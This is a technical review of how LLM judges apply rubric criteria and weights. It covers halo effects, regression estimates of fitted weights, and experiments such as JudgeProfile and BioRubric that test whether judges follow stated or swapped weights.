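Much of this gap seems to come from the judges scoring more harshly than the experts. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of summaries, and when the judges disagreed, they usually scored lower. The judges' rubric penalized capitalization errors, and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lowercase. The judges' rankings of the summaries still correlated positively with the experts', at 0.25 and 0.30. A classifier trained on expert ratings also learns how generous the experts are. But when Haldar and colleagues trained a classifier on the judge's output to correct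 for this, it closed only part of the gap, so even a rescaled score lacks some of the information. The study doesn't establish that the judges use these features when they score.

### One call or one call per criterion

Scoring the same texts in one call and in separate calls helps distinguish illusory from true halo, because any fall in the correlation between criterion scores must come from the judging. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on 125 ENEM essays. Scoring each competency in its own call lowered the median halo statistic from .31 to .16, and the statistic fell for five of the six judges. The test was small and not pre-registered, but it suggests that about half of the measured halo came from scoring the competencies together.

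Less halo doesn't guarantee more accurate scores. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two designs on 1,021 texts with 5,003 human-labeled criterion judgments, drawn from seven benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash served as the judges:

| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one call minus separate calls, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
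| The same without the ELLIPSE essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Total cost, one call per text | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Total cost, one call per criterion | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Verdicts that differ between the designs | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differ when the same whole-rubric call is repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Scoring each criterion in a separate call didn't improve accuracy overall. The advantage of a single call came from ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, where it raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Both judges graded these essays too harshly, and a single call made them less harsh, moving Luna's average from 1.28 levels below the human labels to 1.05. The gain may therefore come more from less harsh grading than from seeing the criteria together. Separate calls did better in two cases, by 5.3 points for Luna on answers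 to everyday questions and by 4.5 for Gemini on assistant replies, but the evidence for both was weaker after correcting for the study's 27 comparisons.

Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost is for the text the judge writes, which includes an explanation for every criterion in either design. Some providers also charge less for instructions that are repeated in every prompt.

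The study's main subject was the decision model, a cheaper kind of judge that reads the whole rubric in one request and returns probabilities for the permitted answers without writing any text. One of these, Jev, judged everything for $0.063. Against language models that judged each criterion in a separate call, it was significantly more accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons and less accurate in 4. A judge that reads all the criteria together can evidently match judges that read them one at a time, although Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether the questions in one request influence each other.

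Separate calls also left the judges' shared mistakes in place. On a sample of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time with separate calls and 96.8% with a single call. If their errors were independent, the rate would have been about 50%. A judge given only one criterion can't copy its scores for the others, so anchoring doesn't explain these mistakes.

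Halo can matter even when accuracy on each criterion stays the same, because it pushes the errors in the same direction. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point on each of three criteria with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the overall score has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) ≈ 0.62. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 1. Scoring each criterion in a separate call is therefore worth the modest extra cost when the pattern of scores across criteria matters or the weights need to have their intended effect, provided a trial on the rubric shows that separate calls make the scores more distinct.

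### Finding a baseline

High correlations between criteria, such as those above 0.93 on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard Auto, are not enough to prove a halo effect. In the ENEM essays, the raw correlations between competencies averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge, and 0.64 for the human scores.

Human scores are an imperfect baseline because they contain halo too, so a judge that matches human correlations may share the human bias. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* reports an experiment in which people rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in true halo. The correlations between their ratings changed relatively little, and only extreme differences in true halo changed them reliably.

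A constructed baseline is easy to make for a language-model judge by replacing some of an essay's facts with false ones, leaving the prose otherwise unchanged, and scoring both versions. The accuracy score should fall. If clarity and style fall too, the cause is halo, since the sentences are as clear and well written as before. The test also gives an estimate of h in the simple model. If the false facts lower accuracy by 2 points and clarity and style by 0.5 each, then h = 0.5, and the judge's weights have half the effect they should. Neither Sunkavalli nor Haldar and colleagues ran this test.

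## What weights judges appear to use

When a judge returns criterion scores along with an overall score, we can estimate how much weight it gave each criterion. This estimate is called a fitted weight. Suppose that, among essays with the same clarity and style scores, one more point for accuracy goes with half a point more overall. The judge then behaves as if accuracy had a weight of 0.5, whatever weight the rubric gives it.

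The method comes from research on human judgment. As *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes it, researchers collect a person's judgments of many objects, estimate how much each quality counted, and compare those estimates with how important the person says each quality is. The two usually agree only in part. The person may not know their own priorities or may judge inconsistently, or the researcher may have measured different qualities from the ones the person had in mind. A gap between a language model's fitted and stated weights also has several possible explanations.

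### Estimating a fitted weight

For overall scores on a numerical scale, the usual tool is linear regression:

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₖxᵢₖ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall score of text i, xᵢⱼ is its score on criterion j, and εᵢ is the part of the overall score that the criterion scores leave unexplained. Least squares picks the βs that make the sum of the squared εᵢ as small as possible, and βⱼ is the fitted weight of criterion j. The share of variance explained is

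R² = 1 − Σεᵢ² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ō is the mean overall score. A judge that computes the 50/30/20 sum exactly has fitted weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an R² of 1. A judge that ignores those weights and takes the plain average has fitted weights of one third each, and its R² is also 1. R² therefore measures how consistently a judge applies some fixed set of weights, and only the βs show which set.

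Fitted weights are easier to compare with stated weights than effective weights are. In the earlier essay example, accuracy had a stated weight of 50% and an effective weight of 13%, because the accuracy scores hardly varied. A judge that computed that sum exactly would still have a fitted weight of 0.5 for accuracy. The small spread only makes the estimate less precise, as its standard error shows:

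SE(βⱼ) ≈ s√VIFⱼ / (σⱼ√n), where VIFⱼ = 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

Here n is the number of texts, s is the standard deviation of the unexplained part, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the scores on criterion j. Rⱼ² is the share of the variation in criterion j that the other criteria explain, and VIF stands for variance inflation factor. With 200 essays, s = 0.3 and uncorrelated criteria, the standard error is about 0.07 for accuracy (σ = 0.3) and 0.02 for style (σ = 1.2). If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.93, the standard error for accuracy triples to 0.22. An estimate of 0.5 would then be compatible with a true weight from about 0.1 to 0.9.

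*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) provides an extreme example of correlated criteria. Three language models scored university students' work on three dimensions, and a regression used those scores to predict the instructors' grades. The correlations between dimensions ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. The highest variance inflation factor was 44.6, which makes a weight's standard error 6.7 times what it would be if the dimensions were uncorrelated. With DeepSeek's scores, the terminology and clarity dimension had a fitted weight of −0.12, even though its scores rose with the instructors' grades. Taken literally, that weight would mean that clearer writing lowers a grade. The regression predicted human grades rather than a judge's own overall scores, but strongly correlated criteria make the fitted weights unreliable in both cases.

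Researchers can reduce the problem by constructing the texts. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Gemini 2.0 scored how well synthetic candidates matched a client's brief. The researchers controlled the candidates' attributes and fitted a linear regression to the scores, so each coefficient estimates the average effect of changing an attribute from a reference profile. They used the regression only as a summary and did not assume that Gemini computes a linear sum.

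A low R² doesn't prove that the fitted weights are wrong. In the chemistry grading data of Rao and Callison-Burch, where teaching assistants added up points, the regression explained nearly all the variation on three of the four questions but only 54.2% on the fourth. On that question, the assistants had given 13 students full marks without marking any criterion as met, apparently because they graded those answers as a whole. They had also adjusted 17.1% of the totals by hand. A few answers graded differently were enough to spoil the fit, but the fitted weights still ran from 1.00 to 2.00 points, in line with the rubric.

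If the judge compares two texts, A and B, the overall result is a choice rather than a number, and logistic regression takes the place of linear regression:

Pr(judge chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Each dⱼ is +1 if A is ahead on criterion j, −1 if B is ahead, and 0 if neither is. The constant b captures any general tendency to choose A. If a criterion has a weight of 0.5, moving the advantage on it from B to A raises z by 1, which multiplies the odds of choosing A by e, or about 2.7. The weights need not add up to 1. They also shrink together when a judge chooses inconsistently, so comparing two judges requires first dividing each judge's weights by their average size.

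### Early evidence from Arena-Hard Auto

Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. A judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, rewrote the judge's prompt to list five criteria without weights. The judge gave a verdict on each criterion and then an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores, averaging over four judges:

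| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They concluded that judges impose weights of their own, favoring style and completeness and nearly ignoring other criteria. But they inferred this from correlations, which, unlike fitted weights, don't hold the other criteria constant. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could barely affect the ranking. Style may have correlated with the overall score because stylish answers were also more complete and correct. In a separate analysis of 12,000 verdicts by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style loaded mostly on one factor (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81). Conciseness loaded mainly on a factor of its own, and safety was almost unrelated to the other criteria.

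A second experiment changed the answers themselves, which is better evidence of what moves the judge. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their top-scoring model, altered all of them in one way, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, limited vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text shortened as far as possible | 63% |
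| Sarcastic, rude tone | 96% |

The judge clearly tolerated a single factual error. The comparison doesn't show how much weight the judge gave correctness relative to style, though, because the changes differed in size. In one long plan for building a chatbot, the false version reversed a single instruction about formatting data, while the sarcastic version mocked the user throughout. Sarcasm also broke the rubric, which asked for a friendly tone under style. The shortened answers lost detail, so they may have lost points for completeness even as they became more concise.

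### Schematic adherence

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same benchmark and five criteria, and fits regressions to individual judgments. It defines schematic adherence as the share of the variance in a judge's overall verdicts that its criterion verdicts explain. Verdicts have five levels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the paper converts to numbers from 1 to 5. It fits both the linear formula and a polynomial that adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair, and takes the higher R² as schematic adherence. The polynomial allows for judges that, for example, give weight to style only when the answer is correct.

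The table gives the results for judges that answered without a separate reasoning stage. Two judges worked on two different sets of models. The last column is the average share of criterion verdicts that the researchers' software couldn't read:

| Judge and model set | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Unexplained variance | Unreadable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, first set | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% | 0.1% |
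| GPT-3.5-Turbo, first set | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B, first set | 0.376 | 0.400 | 60.0% | 5.2% |
| QwQ-32B, second set | 0.369 | 0.394 | 60.6% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, first set | 0.068 | 0.095 | 90.5% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, second set | 0.101 | 0.126 | 87.4% | 16.7% |

Reasoning before answering reduced the unexplained variance to 51.9% for QwQ-32B and 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow the rubric they are given.

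Unreadable verdicts, which the researchers recorded as "no preference", probably account for only part of the unexplained variance. If a judge strongly preferred A on every criterion and overall, but the software couldn't read the criterion verdicts, the data would show a strong overall preference with no criterion preferences to explain it. If such failures are random and the average verdict is close to a tie, a failure rate of p multiplies R² by 1 − p, so a 15% rate would lower an R² of 0.74 to about 0.63. The loss is larger if one side usually wins. But about 60% of the variance was unexplained for QwQ-32B on both sets, even though its failure rate was over six times higher on the first. DeepSeek-R1-32B's adherence was slightly better on the set with more failures.

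Another possible cause is the prompt, which gave no weights and instructed the judge to consider, for each question, how much each criterion should count "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that followed this instruction would use different weights for a proof and a poem, but the regression fits one set of weights to all questions. Suppose such a judge weights two criteria 0.8 and 0.2 on half the questions, and 0.2 and 0.8 on the other half. If the criteria are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best single fit is 0.5 and 0.5, with an R² of 0.74. That leaves 26% of the variance unexplained, about the same share as for GPT-4o-mini, even though this judge follows the prompt exactly.

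Yet this explanation fails if the criteria are strongly correlated. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges. If the two criteria in the example had a correlation of 0.93, changing the weights from question to question would leave only about 1% of the variance unexplained, because any positive weights would give nearly the same total. So if the criteria are almost interchangeable, unusual weights can't explain why the overall verdicts barely follow them. The verdicts would have to depend on something outside the five criteria or contain a lot of noise. Alternatively, the criteria may be less interchangeable from one answer to the next than those correlations suggest. In GPT-4o's 12,000 verdicts in *Style Outweighs Substance*, the factor loadings imply correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 among correctness, completeness and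 style, but weakly negative correlations between those three and conciseness.

The two studies' results differ mostly because they measured different things. Style tracked the overall score almost perfectly in 2024, while all five criteria together explained as little as 10% of it in 2025. The 2024 correlations compare whole models, each scored on hundreds of questions, so noise in individual verdicts averages out. In the 2025 data, the linear R² also rises to 0.998 when model rankings replace individual judgments. Feuer and colleagues warn that such rankings hide the underlying uncertainty. The fit is also near-perfect partly because each set contained only 10 to 12 models and the linear formula has six coefficients to adjust.

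### Twenty-one judges and 87 attributes

Overall verdicts can differ because judges see different qualities in a text or because they value the same qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first perception and the second prioritization, and measures them separately. In the study, 21 judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, chose the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. In separate calls, they also named the answer that had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy, warmth and verbosity. Cao and colleagues presented the answers in both orders and counted an attribute judgment only if it favored the same answer both times.

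Judges often agreed on the attributes even when they disagreed on the winner. Cao and colleagues excluded the two smallest judges, which chose the second answer about 80% of the time regardless of content. Among the remaining 19, two judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and on 85.9% when they chose different ones. The 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers to a request for a home workout routine. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that were consistent about insightfulness rated the first more insightful, so they evidently weighed the two attributes differently.

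The figure of 85.9% depends heavily on the order check. Only 22% of the comparisons passed it for both judges, and these are presumably the clearer ones. Without the check, agreement between judges that chose different winners was 69.5%. Agreement was also lower on several of the attributes that matter most to the verdict. Across all 21 judges, when the winners differed, agreement was 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Some of the disagreement about winners therefore comes from judges assessing the facts differently.

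To isolate the effect of how judges prioritize attributes, Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they conflicted on at least one attribute. When the researchers required 40 shared attributes instead of 20, the disagreement rate fell from 14.5% to 7.5%. The stricter rule also selects different texts, but the drop suggests that part of the disagreement came from differences between the judges that the 20-attribute rule missed.

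The fitted weights are more direct evidence of what judges prioritize. For each judge, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict its choices from its own attribute judgments. The predictions were right about 82% of the time on held-out pairs. To measure reliability, they fitted weights to each half of the data and correlated the two sets. After a standard correction for the smaller size of the halves, reliability ranged from 0.911 to 0.986. The mean correlation between different judges' weights was 0.609.

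Two checks support the conclusion that judges have different weights. Estimation error would reduce the correlation between judges' estimated weights, so the researchers simulated 19 judges with identical true weights and repeated the fit. The simulated judges' weights had a correlation of 0.944, so error explains little of the difference between the real judges. The researchers also replaced each judge's attribute judgments with the majority view of all the judges. The weights still differed, with a mean correlation of 0.575, and predicted the choices about as well as before. In the fit with majority judgments, Gemma-4-31B gave its largest positive weight to following instructions, and Mistral-Small-24B gave its largest to formatting. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to the correctness of the final answer.

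However, different weights don't always lead to different verdicts. When Cao and colleagues replaced a judge's fitted weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the accuracy of predicting the judge's choices fell by only 2.3 percentage points. Replacing the judge's attribute judgments lowered it by 8.3 points. They caution that the two replacements aren't equally large, so the figures don't show which matters more. The small drop from replacing the weights still makes sense, because attributes such as depth, breadth and level of detail overlap so much that moving weight between them changes few verdicts.

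The high reliability also required a lot of data. Within single datasets of 617 to 4,481 pairs, the correlation between the two halves was only 0.19 to 0.78. A grader with a few hundred essays can't expect to estimate dozens of weights reliably and would do better to fit a handful of distinct criteria.

### Refitted weights and rubrics

If a judge assesses individual attributes well but weights them badly, code can apply better weights. Cao and colleagues kept the attribute judgments and fitted new weights for each dataset to its reference labels, which recorded human preferences, AI preferences or benchmark answers. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

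One dataset, RM-Bench, accounts for a large part of that gain. The study's sample from it always paired a plain preferred answer with an elaborately formatted rejected one, so weights that penalize length and formatting are enough to pick the preferred answer. Agreement on RM-Bench rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. On the other 16 datasets, it rose by 3.99 points on average. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, agreement fell by 2.35 points on average, and the strongest judge, Kimi-K3, dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%. The JudgeBench fit had only 463 training pairs for 87 weights. It also replaced the judge's verdict with a fixed weighted sum, which may not let one wrong step outweigh many good qualities.

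Refitting also did better than a form of fine-tuning on all four judges tested when both used 256 labeled pairs per dataset. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better on three of the four.

In the comparison most relevant to weighted prompts, Cao and colleagues took the six attributes with the largest weights in the fit to the reference labels, for each judge and dataset, and wrote them into the prompt as a rubric. They compared this with refitting the weights of the same six attributes in code. The table also reports weight alignment, which is 100 times the cosine similarity between the weights fitted to the judge's verdicts and those fitted to the reference labels. It reaches 100 when the two sets of weights are proportional.

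| Judge | Agreement without a rubric | With a six-criterion rubric | With six refitted weights | Alignment without → with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | 58.9 → 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | 60.5 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | 51.2 → 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | 69.9 → 71.9 |

The rubric helped every judge, but refitting helped three of them more and the fourth equally. Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts improved while its weights moved away from the target. Cao and colleagues conclude that "rubrics do not provide direct control over attribute weights", which is true of the rubrics they tested. Those rubrics named six criteria but left their relative importance to the judges, so the judges had no stated weights to follow or ignore.

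The same data suggest that a rubric can shift a judge's weights in the intended direction. Alignment rose for three of the four judges, including Qwen3.5-9B (14 points) and Qwen3.5-27B (20 points). But the calculation uses attribute judgments made without the rubric. If the rubric made a judge better at recognizing factual errors, its verdicts would follow accuracy more closely, and this could appear in the fit as a larger weight on accuracy. As a follow-up, Cao and colleagues propose asking the attribute questions again with the rubric in the prompt, which would separate the two effects.

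### Comparing fitted weights with stated ones

None of the prompts in these studies assigned numerical weights. *Style Outweighs Substance* listed criteria, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* told the judge to choose the weights itself, and *JudgeProfile* at most named criteria. The studies therefore provide good evidence that judges use their own weights when a prompt doesn't assign any, but no evidence that they ignore assigned weights, such as 50% for accuracy.

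The same method works on a prompt that states numerical weights. A grader can collect criterion scores and overall scores under the 50/30/20 rubric, regress the overall scores on the criterion scores, and check whether the fitted weights are close to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The texts need scores that differ across criteria, or the standard errors will be too large for a useful comparison.

Noise in the criterion scores also biases the estimated weights. If a fifth of the variance in the recorded accuracy scores is random error that doesn't affect the overall score, and the criteria are uncorrelated, a true weight of 0.5 appears as 0.4. So a criterion that the judge scores inconsistently will look less important than it is. Averaging several gradings of each text reduces this bias.

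A good fit also doesn't show how the judge arrived at its score. Cao and colleagues state that their weights describe a judge's "behavior, not its internal computation". A judge might make an overall assessment first and then produce criterion scores to match. The regression could still yield a high R² and plausible weights, even though the judge never combined those scores.

Even fitted weights of exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have two explanations. The judge may have followed the prompt, or it may give accuracy about half the weight whatever the prompt says. To find out which, the grader has to rerun the judge on the same essays with different percentages in the prompt and see whether the fitted weights change.

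## What happens when the stated weights are changed

Two essays are enough to show what should happen when the percentages in a prompt change. Essay A scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for style, and essay B scores 2 for accuracy and 5 for style. If the rubric gives accuracy a weight of p and style the remaining 1 − p, the weighted sums are

Score of A = 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p

Score of B = 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p

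As p rises from 0 to 1, essay A's score rises from 2 to 5 and essay B's falls from 5 to 2. Both essays score 3.5 at p = 0.5, so the winner should change there. A judge that ignores the percentages gives each essay the same score at every p.

A judge may also follow the percentages partway. Say it gives accuracy a weight of p₀ when the prompt contains no weights, and moves a fraction r of the way from there to the stated weight. The weight it actually uses is

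q = (1 − r)p₀ + rp

and A's score rises by 3r points instead of 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. The table compares three judges. The second and third both have p₀ = 0.7, with r = 0 and r = 0.5. Each cell gives the score of A, then the score of B.

| Stated weight of accuracy | Follows the weights | Ignores the weights | Goes halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3, 4.7 | 4.1, 2.9 | 3.2, 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.9, 4.1 | 4.1, 2.9 | 3.5, 3.5 |
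| 0.5 | 3.5, 3.5 | 4.1, 2.9 | 3.8, 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.1, 2.9 | 4.1, 2.9 | 4.1, 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 4.7, 2.3 | 4.1, 2.9 | 4.4, 2.6 |

At a weight of 0.7, all three judges return the same scores, so a grader who tried only a 70/30 rubric would conclude that they all follow it.

The judge with r = 0.5 changes its winner at a stated weight of 0.3 rather than 0.5. With r = 0.2, the winner would never change because q would never fall below 0.56, but A's score would still move by up to 0.6 points. Recording only the winner can therefore make a judge that responds weakly to the weights look like one that ignores them.

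With many texts, r comes from a regression. Let dᵢ be the accuracy score of text i minus its style score. Then

oᵢ(p) = aᵢ + r·p·dᵢ + ε

where oᵢ(p) is the overall score at weight p, aᵢ is a separate constant for each text, and ε is noise. Take 40 essays whose accuracy and style scores differ by 1.5 points, the five weights in the table, and noise of half a point in each score. The standard error of r is then about 0.08, which is small enough to tell a judge that follows the weights from one that goes halfway. If the rubric has a third criterion, its weight can stay fixed while the other two trade places.

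The criterion scores have to come from the judge itself. If a halo effect has narrowed the gap between them, changing the weights should move the overall score less, and anyone who used criterion scores from another source would wrongly blame the weighting for the small change.

The grader also has to run the unchanged prompt twice, because a judge's scores vary even when the prompt stays the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale for seven judges on five benchmarks, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. When they repeated the original prompt on news summaries, GPT-5.4 gave the same score 86.2% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 97.7%. With the reversed scale, agreement with the original scores was 81.9% for GPT-5.4 and 80.8% for Gemma, a drop of about 4 points and 17 points respectively. Without the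 repeated run, the two judges would have looked equally reliable. Agreement fell below the level of the repeated run in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30. The experiment didn't involve weights, but it shows that the numbers in a rubric can affect recent judges' scores in ways its text doesn't justify.

### Two true biographies

In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar simplified the weight test by swapping two weights and recording only the winner. The test set, BioRubric, has 600 families of prompts. Each family contains two two-sentence biographies of the same person, built from facts in the open database Wikidata. Both biographies are true and give the same occupation, but they differ in one other fact, such as which award, notable work or field they mention. In the family for Loretta Graziano Breuning, one biography gives her field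 as happiness and the other as management.

The original rubric gives more weight to one of these two facts, and a swapped rubric gives more weight to the other, so the swap should change which biography wins. Two paraphrases of the original rubric should leave the winner unchanged. The judge only has to identify which fact appears in which biography, so its mistakes can't come from the difficulty of assessing accuracy or style.

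Uyar tested two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither could reason before answering, because Uyar took the verdict from the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". Uyar ran each prompt twice, with the biographies in opposite orders, and the biography with the higher average log-probability won. The table also includes a stricter prompt, with a more forceful instruction to follow the criterion.

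| | Qwen, standard | Qwen, strict | Llama, standard | Llama, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original rubric | 78.3% | 86.3% | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| Right on all four versions | 49.8% | 67.0% | 21.7% | 13.2% |
| Right after the swap, if right on the original | 74.0% | 84.9% | 42.9% | 39.9% |
| Right on both paraphrases, if right on the original | 89.6% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 67.6% |
| Verdict depends on the order of the biographies | 29.2% | 20.3% | 94.4% | 99.8% |

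A judge that guessed would get all four versions right about 6% of the time. The original and swapped rubrics alone are easier to interpret. A judge that ignored the weights would pick the same biography both times, so it would never get both right, and a judge that guessed would get both right in 25% of families. Multiplying the first and third rows gives 57.9% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama under the standard prompt. Qwen clearly used the weights, though far from reliably, while Llama did little better than guessing.

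Llama's accuracy on the original rubrics is also misleading. Llama was right on 72.7% of them, but the same figures imply that it was right on at most 58.5% of the swapped rubrics. Swapping two weights shouldn't make the choice harder, so something other than the weights must have favored the original winners.

### The order of the answers

Most of Llama's trouble came from the order of the biographies. Under the standard prompt, it chose whichever came first 92.2% of the time. It could still score above 50% because Uyar averaged its probabilities over both orders. If Llama gives biography X a probability of 0.9 when X comes first, and biography Y 0.8 when Y comes first, it picks the first one both times, but the average favors X. The weights may have shifted Llama's probabilities without changing its choice. A grader who used a single order and looked only at Llama's choice would have gotten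 the first biography almost every time.

Qwen was less affected, and order doesn't explain all of its failures. In 184 families, its verdicts were the same in both orders for every version of the rubric, but the share of families with all four versions right was still 21.7 points below its accuracy on the original rubric. In the other 416 families, the gap was 31.5 points. Uyar also read 50 of Qwen's failures and attributed 34 to order and 15 to a failure to follow the rubric. The 15 is probably too low, because Uyar counted any failure that showed both problems as an order effect.

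The stricter prompt improved Qwen's results but worsened Llama's. Llama chose the first biography 99.4% of the time under that prompt, so telling a judge to use the criterion evidently doesn't ensure that it will.

Both models did much better on a companion test in which the rubric was an answer key, so they didn't have to work out the winner from relative weights. A swapped key might say, wrongly, that São Tomé and Príncipe uses the Eastern Caribbean dollar. Qwen judged all four versions according to the key in 98.3% of these families, and Llama did so in 97.2%. Both could usually follow a changed instruction, even one that contradicted the facts.

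BioRubric is the best published evidence on changed weights, but it is limited. It is a study by one independent author, Uyar, of two small models that are now two years old. BioRubric doesn't report the numerical weights, and its test depends only on which of the two weights is larger, so a judge that treated 60/40 and 90/10 alike could still get a perfect score.

### Reversing a criterion

Several other experiments changed the criteria themselves rather than their weights. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench and had Mistral-7B reverse one criterion for each, leaving the conversation and the answer the same. The researchers expected the verdict to flip every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answers and in 32.2% when Llama had.

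Gemma and Llama were not the judges. A single judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded both sets of answers, so the two figures don't compare two judges.

A flip also wasn't always the right response. Take a criterion that requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor, and reverse it so that the answer must recommend against seeing one. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both. Only a strict negation, such as "does not recommend seeing a doctor", would force the verdict to change. The pattern of verdicts fits this explanation:

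| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 168 | 322 |
| Failed both times | 824 | 646 |
| Passed both times | 8 | 31 |

Nearly all the verdicts that didn't flip were failures on both criteria, which may often have been correct. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning was reversed, but a reversed meaning isn't necessarily a strict negation, so an answer can fail both. An answer should rarely pass both, and that happened in just 0.8% and 3.1% of pairs. The judge's true error rate could be anywhere between these figures and the much larger ones that Bagaria and colleagues report, depending on how Mistral-7B phrased the reversals.

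In a companion experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that broke it. The judge classified both answers correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Some of the constructed answers may have been faulty, and the judge's settings made its verdicts partly random. But because the judge so often failed to distinguish an answer that met the criterion from one that broke it, its verdicts provide little evidence about whether judges respond to a change in the criterion.

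### Instructions that agree with the judge's habits

In an older experiment, *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) added instructions instead of changing them. They gave judges three prompts of increasing detail. The first asked for a score from 1 to 5 for overall quality, the second named a criterion, such as "logicality", and the third also defined the criterion and described each score. For logicality, a story full of absurd things would get 1, and a story that complied completely with common sense would get 5. The researchers compared the judges' scores with human scores for 34 criteria from eight datasets.

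| Correlation with human scores | Overall quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the definition and the score descriptions added almost nothing to the bare name of the criterion. Phi-3 did worse with them.

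This could mean that GPT-4 Turbo ignored the descriptions, or that it already applied the criteria the way the human raters did. Murugadoss and colleagues favor the second explanation, and the differences between datasets support it. The full rubric helped most where the criteria were unusual. On a set of generated stories, it raised the average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340. On news summaries, which were scored on familiar criteria like fluency and coherence, the correlation only rose from 0.369 to 0.376.

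More detail can't distinguish obedience from agreement if the details ask for what the judge would have done anyway.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, dealt with this by asking for verdicts that judges would not normally give. Their 13 judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labeled requests as safe or unsafe according to a policy in the prompt. With an ordinary policy, the judges' accuracy was within about 2 percentage points of their accuracy with no policy, which matches the finding of Murugadoss and colleagues.

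The researchers then changed the policy and kept the requests the same. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, every mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, including neutral requests for information. On a set of prompts in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but on average only about 5% did.

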